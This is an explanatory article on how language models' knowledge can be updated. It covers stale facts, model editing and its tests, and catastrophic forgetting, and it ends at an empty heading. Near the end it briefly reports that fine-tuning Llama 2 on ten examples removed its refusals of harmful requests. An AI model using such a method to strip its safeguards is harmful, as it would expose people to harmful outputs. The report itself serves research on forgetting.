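# Updating what a language model knows without overwriting it: catastrophic forgetting, knowledge graphs and model editing

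## What it means to update what a language model knows

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. The same weights hold its knowledge of chemistry, French grammar and the management of a company. Updating that knowledge means getting the model to answer correctly about something that changed after training ended or that the training text had wrong. This is hard to do without making its other answers worse.

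Pre-training, the first stage of training, aims only at prediction. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write its objective as a loss to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the length of a passage in tokens and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss over a vast collection of books, websites and papers. A model trained on many articles about a company learns to put a high probability on the right name after the words "its chief executive is", because that lowers the loss. In this loose sense the model knows who runs the company, although the formula has no term for facts.

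The collection ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Developers usually give an approximate date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the true cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one, but no later than the release date, since most providers don't change a model's weights after release. Asking the model is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that give too early a cutoff and also invent events from long after their training.

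At the present scale of models and data, retraining from scratch costs too much to do for every change. Training an existing model further on new text is cheaper, but it is still impractical for the largest models and risks catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier learning. This is why *LLMLagBench* finds that major updates are rare between releases.

### Norvane, and facts as triples

Ada Lind became chief executive of Norvane, an invented firm, in 2021 and holds the post until 1 March 2026, when Tomas Reyes replaces her. A model whose training text ends in late 2025 cannot learn of Reyes's appointment from that text unless the firm announced it early. If a user asks in April 2026 who runs Norvane, the model will probably answer Lind, or else name someone who never held the job.

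Both answers are wrong. Lind is a stale fact, one that used to be correct, and the other name is made up. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to sort six models' answers to 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. He had once held the job, but the right answer was Luis Enrique. Stale answers are as fluent as correct ones. Elbadry and colleagues also tried to identify the changed facts using existing detectors, which look for signs of uncertainty or error. The detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All six models were fairly small open models with cutoffs no later than June 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

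Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Norvane, chief executive, Ada Lind). Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define an edit as a change from one triple to another with a different object, here from Lind to Reyes. A bare triple carries no date, which matters a good deal for a job that changes hands. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, therefore attach a start and an end:

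- (Norvane, chief executive, Ada Lind, 2021, 1 March 2026)
- (Norvane, chief executive, Tomas Reyes, 1 March 2026, no end yet)

Elbadry and colleagues include the start date in the interval and exclude the end date, so a question about 1 March has exactly one right answer, Reyes. Under their test for staleness, a fact has drifted for a given model if the right answer at the model's cutoff differs from the right answer now.

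This notation works unusually well for facts about chief executives but badly for events. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. To record what became of every old ward, Phan and Nguyen (2026) needed 10,566 pairs of old and new units in *ViAdminShift*, and no single pair describes the whole reform. Ren and colleagues represent an event as a set of questions and answers, which captures more of it but loses the simplicity of one record per fact.

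Triples are also poorly suited to expressing degrees. Norvane can depend on one customer more or less heavily, but a triple is either in the store or absent from it. A triple also leaves out context. If a group of shareholders contests the appointment of Reyes in court, the triple (Norvane, chief executive, Tomas Reyes) doesn't record the dispute. Stores can add such details in notes attached to a triple. Wikidata, a public store of facts that volunteers maintain, has a note for "statement disputed by", and it can hold several values for the length of a river, each with the method of measurement. These notes help, but a program reading the store can overlook any of them.

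### Two places to keep a later fact

Developers can put the news about Reyes into the weights, by further training or by a targeted change, so that the model itself gives his name a high probability. Or they can keep it outside the model, in a document, a database or a knowledge graph (a store of triples in which entities are nodes and relations are labelled links). When someone asks about it, software fetches it and adds it to the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web before answering works this way.

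Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the two approaches in-weight and in-context learning, and find problems with both. Frequent changes to the weights cause forgetting, unstable training and a declining ability to learn anything further. An outside store leaves the weights alone, but it either grows without limit or has to be compressed, which risks losing something important. Long prompts take more computation and tend to make the answers worse. A model with frozen weights also cannot adapt to a deep shift in the kind of material it faces. They propose storing new material in an outside memory at once and training some of it into the weights later, in rare and careful updates. Their proposal is a conceptual framework, and the objections to outside memory apply more strongly to skills than to a fact like the Norvane appointment, which fits in one line of a prompt.

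Continual learning is learning from a sequence of new material while keeping earlier learning. Researchers disagree about where the learning has to happen. In the traditional formulation that Chen and colleagues give, a single model with weights $\theta$ meets tasks $1$ to $T$ one after another and should end with a low total loss over all of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\bigl[L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) + \dots + L_T(\theta)\bigr]$$

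where $L_t(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on the data for task $t$. Only $\theta$ can change here, so writing Reyes into a database would not count as learning at all. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a wider formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

An update $U_n$ takes the weights $\theta_n$, the state $s_n$ that the system keeps outside them, and new experience $e_n$, and may change the weights, the outside state or both. Under this definition, the database entry counts as an update. The benchmark's designers count an update as learning only if later performance also improves, and they note that keeping state does not by itself make an agent more capable.

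*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) objects to the usual emphasis on managing context and preventing forgetting, and defines continual learning as growing competence while the world changes. The objection has some merit, because a model that nobody updates forgets nothing but still gets Norvane wrong.

### Four operations on a fact

"Without overwriting" means something different for each of the four things one might want to do to a fact. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) lists insertion, modification and erasure as the basic operations, and Yin and colleagues split modification in two, according to whether the world changed or the model was wrong to begin with.

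Adding a fact is the simplest kind of update. If Norvane opens its first foreign office, in Oslo, the new triple (Norvane, foreign office, Oslo) replaces no earlier value. Updating "without overwriting" then only means leaving every other fact unchanged.

Replacing a value is harder, because the model has to keep the old value but stop giving it by default. After Reyes succeeds Lind, it is still true that Lind ran the firm in 2025. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, require the updated model to answer "Reyes" when a question is dated after the change, "Lind" when it is dated before, and "Reyes" when it has no date.

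After an edit to its weights, a model often answers questions about the past incorrectly. Yin and colleagues tested an editing method called ROME on GPT-J, an older open model, using 8,820 facts with dated histories. The edited model correctly answered 99.99% of the dated questions about the new value but only 2.41% of those about the old one. The first score is inflated because ROME had optimised for those exact prompts; on questions that used words like "present" in place of a date, the score was 81.64%. Huang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on Llama 3, using 1,000 real changes of value and counting how often an edited model correctly answered the dated questions about both the old and new values. Their own method succeeded on 37.4% of the changes, up from 19.4% for the best earlier method.

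A model can also know both the old and the new fact but give the old one by default. Phan and Nguyen found at least 20 models that knew of the Vietnamese reform. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of them gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. When the question included a date later than the reform, they gave the new answer more often, and in the best cases every time. These models therefore knew both provinces, but most people ask without mentioning a date and would usually get the outdated one.

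Unlike a value that has become outdated, a value that was never true should not be kept as history. If the training text said Lind took over in 2019, when she did so in 2021, keeping the earlier date as history would preserve a falsehood. At most, a store might record that somebody once believed it. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* page asks editors to make this distinction by hand. They keep the start and end dates on a former value that was true in its time, and mark the current one "preferred". They mark a value that was never true "deprecated", which hides it from ordinary queries and warns other editors against adding it again.

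Logicians distinguished between replacing and correcting knowledge long before language models existed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon separate an update, made when the world has changed, from a revision, made on new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argue that no single set of rules suits both. In practice, it is hard to tell which one is needed. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner that believes a bird called Tweety has a broken wing and then meets evidence to the contrary. The wing may have healed or may never have been broken, and the evidence alone is not enough to tell which. Similarly, an undated web page naming Reyes as chief executive could be reporting that Reyes succeeded Lind or correcting a mistaken belief that Lind held the post.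 Lind belongs in the history only if there was a succession.

Removing a fact is the only kind of update in which the old value should disappear. Suppose Lind's home address got into the training text and she wants it removed. Keeping it as history or as a deprecated entry would defeat the purpose, and Wikidata's rules do not allow deprecation as a way of keeping personal information that has no public source. The deletion should still leave related facts intact, such as the model's record of Lind's years at Norvane.

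### Four tests of an update

Ren and colleagues define four tests to run on a model after the replacement, whatever method was used. Each test's score is the share of questions on which the updated model gives the required answer.

| Test | What it checks | Question about Norvane | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question gets the new answer | Who is the chief executive of Norvane? | Tomas Reyes |
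| Generalisation | A reworded question gets it too | Who is in charge at Norvane these days? | Tomas Reyes |
| Locality | Answers to unrelated questions stay the same | In which country does Norvane have its head office? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | The model can reason with the new fact | Which university did Norvane's chief executive attend? | Reyes's university, not Lind's |

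The locality test compares the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after an update. If the model put a company's head office in the wrong country before the update, it passes by giving the same wrong answer afterward. This is a sensible way to measure side effects, but a high locality score doesn't show that the unrelated answers are true.

Portability came later than the other three. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it because earlier tests of generalisation mostly reworded the question, and found that most editing methods of the time had difficulty carrying a changed fact over to related ones. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a new American president, after which the answer to "Which political party does the current President belong to?" may also have to change. It also counts reversed questions, such as "Which firm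 does Tomas Reyes run?", as tests of portability. For questions that chain two facts together, it requires that the model already know the second fact. If the training text never mentioned where Reyes studied, we can't judge the update by a wrong answer about his university.

None of the four covers who ran Norvane in 2025, so a model that named Reyes as chief executive for every year since 2021 could get full marks on the whole table. Yin and colleagues made the same complaint about the evaluations of their day, which checked that the edit had added the new fact and left irrelevant ones unchanged, but didn't test the value it had replaced.

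## Why learning a new fact disturbs old ones

Researchers test locality because training a network on one fact can change its answers about other things. Psychologists encountered this problem in the late 1980s, when many hoped to use small neural networks as models of human memory. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on one set of addition problems and then on another. Soon after the switch, it got almost all of the first set wrong.

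### The arithmetic experiment

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network to check the result and describe its design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had its own 12 input units, and three adjacent units were active for each digit. In the same position, the digits 1 and 2 therefore shared two active units, 1 and 3 shared one, and 1 and 4 shared none. The other four input units encoded the operation, and the output units encoded the answer in the same way as the digits. Training used backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to the error and shifts every weight a little to reduce it.

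McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a digit, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that add 2. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

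The scoring was strict, because an answer counted as correct only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its correct value. A looser rule takes whichever possible answer is closest to the output. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg, the accuracy of McCloskey and Cohen's network on the old sums still fell steeply under this rule, to 57% after one pass through the new sums and 30% after two. Yet the same design learned all the sums without trouble when they came in random order.

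People forget too, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment that French describes, Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The participants forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task, it forgot the first list abruptly.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting when networks studied items one after another. Ratcliff also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either fell or went up and down, though one would expect it to improve.

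French treats both results as severe cases of an older difficulty, the stability-plasticity dilemma. Any memory has to be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep the old material intact. People who worked with these networks already knew that new learning would do some damage, but they were surprised by how much it did.

### How training on one key moves another

The simplest network that can store facts has one layer of weights. Each fact pairs a key, a list of numbers representing the question, with a value, the answer. The network multiplies each number in the key $k$ by the matching weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product $y = w \cdot k$. It uses the same weights $w$ for every key.

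Suppose training presents a new key $k_{\text{new}}$ whose answer should be $t$. A gradient step, the basic move of training, shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - w\cdot k_{\text{new}})\,k_{\text{new}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the bracket is the current error. The weights have changed for every key, so the answer for an old key changes as well:

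$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = \eta\,(t - w\cdot k_{\text{new}})\,(k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}})$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. The old answer changes in proportion to this overlap, whether or not it needed correcting, and stays the same if the overlap is zero.

Suppose a model is trained on two questions about Norvane, one after the other. "Did Lind run Norvane in 2025?" has the key (1, 0) and the answer yes, coded as +1. "Does Lind run Norvane in April 2026?" has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the answer no, coded as −1. The questions are similar, and their keys have a dot product of 0.8. The weights start at zero, and training on each question continues until its error is zero.

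| Stage of training | Weights | Answer for 2025 (should be +1) | Answer for 2026 (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 question alone | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.8 |
| Then the 2026 question alone | (−0.44, −1.08) | −0.44 | −1 |
| Then the 2025 question again | (1, −1.08) | +1 | +0.15 |
| After many more alternations | close to (1, −3) | about +1 | about −1 |

After the first stage, the answer for 2026 is off by 1.8. Correcting this error adds −1.8 × (0.8, 0.6), or (−1.44, −1.08), to the weights. This changes the answer for 2025 by −1.8 × 0.8 = −1.44, which flips it from yes to no. If the second key had been (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with the first, the final weights would have been (1, −1) and both answers would have been right.

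The network could have kept the 2025 answer despite the overlapping keys, because the weights (1, −3) answer both questions correctly. The answer was lost because of the order of training. Training on the 2026 question alone moved the weights to the nearest values that answered it correctly, and the error being reduced didn't depend on the 2025 answer. Alternating between the two questions converges to (1, −3). Each correction leaves an error on the other question 0.8 times as large as the one it removed, so after 20 corrections the remaining error is about 0.02.

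Hetherington and Seidenberg made much the same argument about the sums. Their copy of the network also failed when the problems came in strict blocks. They then phased the new problems in and the old ones out over five stages, much as a school exercise book does. The network still got 91% of the first set right thirty-five passes after it last practised them. Even after strict blocks, it retained a trace of the old sums. Three passes of retraining raised its accuracy on them from 12.5% to 86.3%, and it relearned them faster than it learned a new set of similar difficulty. Hetherington and Seidenberg cautioned that toy simulations, including their own, couldn't settle how far the problem extends.

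The order of learning seems to matter for some animals too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. Switching back to 40 seconds took them as long as the first switch, as though they had forgotten the original interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch quickly between them.

### The same effect in a language model

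Each layer of a language model computes its own representation of the question, and training can change all of these representations, so the model has no fixed list of keys. A version of the rule still holds for small training steps, with gradients in place of keys. The gradient of an answer lists how sensitive that answer is to each weight, and a step on one example changes the answer to another example in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets out these dot products for language models and uses the term "negative interference" for cases where training on one example makes others worse. Interference of this kind would not arise if the dot products between different examples were all zero, but in practice they rarely are.

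Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether overlap determines how much a model forgets. They trained a language model on invented facts that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had names spliced together from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. When it learned a million facts about locations with realistic names, its accuracy on facts it had known before and had not practised since fell 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points for every number of new facts tested.

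Names and identifiers differ in more than overlap, so Kaplan and colleagues also built two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two pieces of each spliced name with random ones. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. From random identifiers to full names, the similarities were 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order. This steady rise in loss with similarity is better evidence than a comparison of the two extremes alone.

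Their explanation is the two-key example on a larger scale. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap. For many new facts at once, they estimate the chance of losing an old one as

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $m$ is the margin by which the correct answer led its nearest rival, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. Ten thousand new facts with an overlap of 0.1 give $S = 100$, while the same number with an overlap of 0.7 give 4,900, and the square root makes the disturbance seven times as large. A fact that the model held by a wide margin can survive what would flip a doubtful one. Kaplan and colleagues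 use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it shouldn't be read as giving the actual number of lost facts.

The answers in a batch of new facts matter as well as the keys. Facts about people often come in the same form, such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]", and this gives their keys a common part. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, write the key of fact $i$ as

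$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that all the keys share, $e_i$ is the part that belongs to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The individual parts hardly overlap, so any two keys have a dot product of about $\alpha$. Learning a new fact therefore shifts the model's output for every old one. These shifts mostly cancel if the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, but they add up if the answers all come from one region of it, and the outputs for the old facts then move together. For example, training a model on a thousand new appointments at Norwegian firms might do more harm than training it on a thousand appointments around the world, although nobody in these experiments tested that case.

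### What overlap is good for

French attributes both the forgetting and the usefulness of these networks to their single set of shared weights. The two-key example shows both. After training on the 2025 question alone, the network answered +0.8 for 2026. That answer was wrong, but it came from the similarity between the questions, and such answers are often right. Overlap does the most harm when similar questions have very different answers. Suppose the second question had instead been "Was Lind in charge of Norvane in 2025?", with the same key (0.8, 0.6) and the answer +1. The network would have answered +0.8 without further training, and correcting the remaining error of 0.2 would have moved the original answer by only 0.16, from 1 to 1.16.

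An update must both generalise and stay local. The model must answer "Reyes" to "Who is in charge at Norvane these days?" but not to "Who is the chief executive of Norvane's largest customer?", even though the second question's wording is arguably closer to the edited question. A network with no overlap would keep the edit local but fail to generalise it.

A lookup table keeps each answer at its own address, so writing to one address leaves the others alone. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) compares this arrangement with a memory that stores facts as overlapping vectors. Two statements about French cities had vectors with a similarity of about 0.7, whereas two different hash addresses, which a program computes from the exact content of an entry, have an overlap of exactly zero. In the memory with overlapping vectors, recall collapsed by the time it held between 20 and 75 facts, and sooner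 when the facts were more alike. But storing facts about France as similar vectors also helps a model use them in new contexts. A lookup table that holds an answer to "Who is the chief executive of Norvane?" returns nothing for "Who runs Norvane?" unless another program identifies the questions as equivalent.

Some early networks let researchers adjust the balance between generalising and avoiding interference. French describes one called ALCOVE, in which each unit of the middle layer responded only to inputs within a certain distance. Increasing that distance increased both generalisation and interference, and reducing it far enough made the network almost a lookup table. Other researchers reduced overlap by letting only a few units respond to each input. This reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at handling new examples and telling inputs apart.

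Too much generalisation is also a problem for memory. A network can learn to reproduce so many patterns that it copies whatever it receives. If the network recognises familiar patterns by how well it reproduces them, it will then treat new patterns as familiar too. Sharkey and Sharkey called this catastrophic remembering. It resembles Ratcliff's finding that more learning could make it harder to tell old items from new.

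Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, think that sharing need not be harmful and that much of the damage comes from organising it badly. Their simplest example is the function $y = |x|$, whose graph is a V. A network they built by hand represents the symmetry of the V once and uses it for both sides. Training it on a slightly steeper slope for positive $x$ alone also steepens the negative side, and training it back restores both. An ordinary network can fit the same V in separate pieces, and repeated training on the positive side then corrupts the negative one. They found the same contrast in networks that draw pictures, where changing a single weight in a well-organised network could open the mouth of a skull and leave the rest of the face intact.

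This qualifies the simple story about overlap, but it has limits. The new material has to fit the way the network is organised, and even a compatible change can break that organisation if it is too large. The well-organised networks came from hand design or from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and Lehman and Stanley expect ordinary training to produce disorganised ones. It is also unclear how much good organisation could help with a fact like Reyes's appointment, since no regularity would have let the network predict it. Good organisation might help more with what follows from the appointment, such as which university the chief executive attended.

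Palit and colleagues trained a small language model on the manufacturers of real products, where the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. The model learned these facts faster than arbitrary facts about invented people, because the keys had something in common that helped predict the answers. But the shift that helped with the new facts also kept the model from recalling older ones, and further training did not bring them back. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts differed in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

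### Telling interference from other failures

A wrong answer after an update can come from a lack of capacity rather than from interference, meaning that no setting of the network's weights answers every question correctly. If we add a third question to the two about Lind, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the answer +1, the weights (1, −3) give −1.8 for it. No other pair of weights gets all three right either, so changing the order of training wouldn't help.

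Language models can reach this point too. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, put the usual capacity at 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and then trained it further on Spanish while penalising changes to its earlier predictions. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on just 20 tokens per weight had spare capacity, and with the same kind of penalty it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Marek and colleagues conclude that a model can learn without forgetting if it has spare capacity and its training includes some signal from the old material. The weights (1, −3) are a small example of this. The random identifiers in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment are also evidence that lack of room wasn't the main cause there,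 since a million facts about them would have taken up space too.

Interference also depends partly on model size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of common and rare tasks. In one test they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Small networks learned a little of it at each appearance and lost it again while training on the common tasks, whereas larger networks kept what they had learned and built on it. The small networks could represent the rare task, but training on common tasks kept changing the weights it needed. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak updates that didn't disturb the rare one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues also saw less interference in larger language models, across sizes from 4 million to 4 billion weights. Mixing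 old and new material therefore means that training can repair the damage to a fact each time it reappears, but it doesn't remove interference, and rare facts reappear less often.

Stale facts are a different problem, because a model can give one even if none of its weights have changed, and the update is meant to overwrite some of what the model stored. The undated question "Who runs Norvane?" has the same key before and after the succession, so the same weights can't return only Lind at one time and only Reyes at the other. Adding a date to the question makes the keys differ, but perhaps only slightly. In the two-key example, an overlap of 0.8 requires a second weight of −3. An overlap of 0.99 would require about −14, and an overlap of 1 has no solution. This may partly explain why the edited model in Yin and colleagues' tests answered so few dated questions about earlier values.

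A network can also lose its ability to learn, which Dorovatas and colleagues list among the results of frequent weight changes. It may then keep its old answers while further training hardly changes its answers to new questions. In the two-key example, training on the 2026 question would then leave the weights near (1, 0), and the network would still answer yes. Testing an update for reliability and locality can distinguish this from interference. A model that can no longer learn about Reyes fails on reliability but may pass on locality, while a model with interference gives the right name for Norvane and the wrong ones for other firms.

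## How much is forgotten, and whether it is erased or out of reach

A developer could keep a model current by training it on each piece of news as it arrives. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, using twenty invented facts and Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. They trained the model on one fact at a time, merged each change into its weights before training on the next, and never repeated earlier facts.

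### Twenty facts, one after another

Most of the invented facts contradict common knowledge. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Some test questions only required the model to state the fact. Others required it to use the fact, such as working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, an answer had to reach the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without drawing the conclusion.

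O'Neill and colleagues compared training a model on the same sentence, repeated in two fixed formats, with training it on 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After learning a single fact from repeated statements, the model could often recite it but not use it, and its lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above its strict score. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

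The difference grew as training added more facts. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen under strict grading, and the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, scored in between, at 13% to 31%.

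To test whether varied examples store a fact more firmly, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one original fact and then ten later ones, varying the training text separately for the original and later facts. They did this for 24 original facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after training on the later ones.

| | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
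|---|---|---|
| Original fact from repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Switching the original fact to varied examples had no clear effect (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). If the same holds for real news, whether a model still names Reyes a year from now depends more on how its developers teach it later facts than on how they taught it about his appointment.

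It is less certain that variety itself protects the older facts. Twenty-four training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for the size of the updates, and they say smaller updates may explain part of the benefit. Comparing repeated and varied training with updates of equal size would settle the question.

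They also tried to reduce forgetting by adding a penalty that pushed each update in a different direction from earlier ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between updates fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on questions that required using the older facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. The penalty had little overlap to remove because the updates hardly overlapped to begin with.

### Three meanings of "forgotten"

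A model whose accuracy has fallen to 1% has almost stopped giving the right answers, but the facts may still be in its weights. "Forgotten" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning | Test | Sign that the model still has the fact about Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Not answered | Ask the question in the ordinary way | It answers "Reyes" |
| Not recoverable by prompting | Leave the weights alone and try other prompts that don't contain the answer | Some other prompt brings out "Reyes" |
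| Not present in the weights | Look for traces inside the model, undo part of the update, or retrain briefly on other old facts and ask again | "Reyes" comes back although nothing in the test supplied the name |

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a strict version of the prompting test to models trained to forget something. Only the prompt may change, and the model must always pick its most probable next token. Prompts that emphasised the key words of a question recovered about twice as much of the supposedly removed knowledge as sampling answers at random did. The paper objects to recovery by further training, because that produces a new model. This is a fair objection if we want to know what a user could get out of the model as it stands, but it matters less if we want to know whether the old learning survived, as long as the retraining contains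 none of the answers under test.

Recovering a fact shows that it was in the weights, but no test can prove that a fact is absent, because another method might still find it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private information in language models, therefore uses "hidden" only to describe behaviour. A low recovery rate does not establish that the information is gone or that it is intact.

Relearning speed, which Hetherington and Seidenberg used as a sign that their network had kept something, is also hard to interpret, and slow relearning is weak evidence of erasure. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version without some of its rules. The longer they trained on the second version, the more steps they needed to relearn the missing rules. This slowdown began while a linear probe, a simple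 classifier that reads a network's internal state, still scored close to 100%. The networks still represented what they needed, but training had made the old rules so improbable that reversing the change took time.

### Traces of facts the model no longer gives

O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces in the model's probabilities. For each fact they chose one standard sentence and measured how much of the gain from training remained:

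$$r = \frac{\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{original}}}{\log p_{\text{just trained}} - \log p_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the sentence. The ratio is 1 just after the model has learned the fact and 0 if the probability has returned to its starting value. In 54 cases across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a given fact after learning the twentieth. The median ratio in these cases was 0.69.

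The ratio is easy to misread because it uses logarithms. Suppose training raised the log-probability of a sentence from −40 to −10. If 69% of that gain remains, the log-probability is now −19.3. The sentence is about a billion times as probable as in the original model, but about 11,000 times less probable than just after training. A model can therefore keep most of the gain and still be very unlikely to produce the fact.

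In the 54 cases, the model gave 327 wrong answers, and 225 of these (68.8%) contained content from a fact it had learned later. Asked about Zorvathine, for example, it might describe a newer invention. This suggests that the newer facts were displacing the old ones when the model answered.

General damage to the model is another possible explanation. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated tasks in mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It could still use the taught facts when O'Neill and colleagues put them back into the prompt, correctly answering 77.4% of the questions that required them. But both checks used the model trained on varied examples, while the 54 failures come from training on repeated statements, which moved the weights further and may have done more damage.

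O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence for lost access indirect because it rests on one sentence per fact and they didn't show that the answers could be recovered. Some of the remaining gain might also be unrelated to the particular fact, because training on twenty strange statements could make any strange statement of the same kind somewhat more probable.

### Bringing facts back by training on others

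Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, recovered answers that a model appeared to have forgotten. They trained a new model on descriptions of 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers, and then on questions about them. They next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

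They then took copies of the model from various points in this training. They trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts should score close to zero on this test, because the half it was trained on doesn't contain the answers. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and one from the end of training scored 96%. This test also required the whole answer to be right, whereas the score that had fallen to 10% counted only the first token.

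This is what Zheng and colleagues mean by spurious forgetting. They think the model had lost its "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. In support, they found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the original question training had, as though undoing it. Freezing the model's lower layers while it learned about the new people raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

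They report a similar reversal in safety training, but it is weaker evidence that what was forgotten was out of reach rather than erased. Training on ten examples took Llama 2's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. Refusing is one general behaviour, so ten examples might have taught it afresh, whereas a model could not learn thousands of people's birthdays from examples of other people's.

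### A collapse that partly reverses itself

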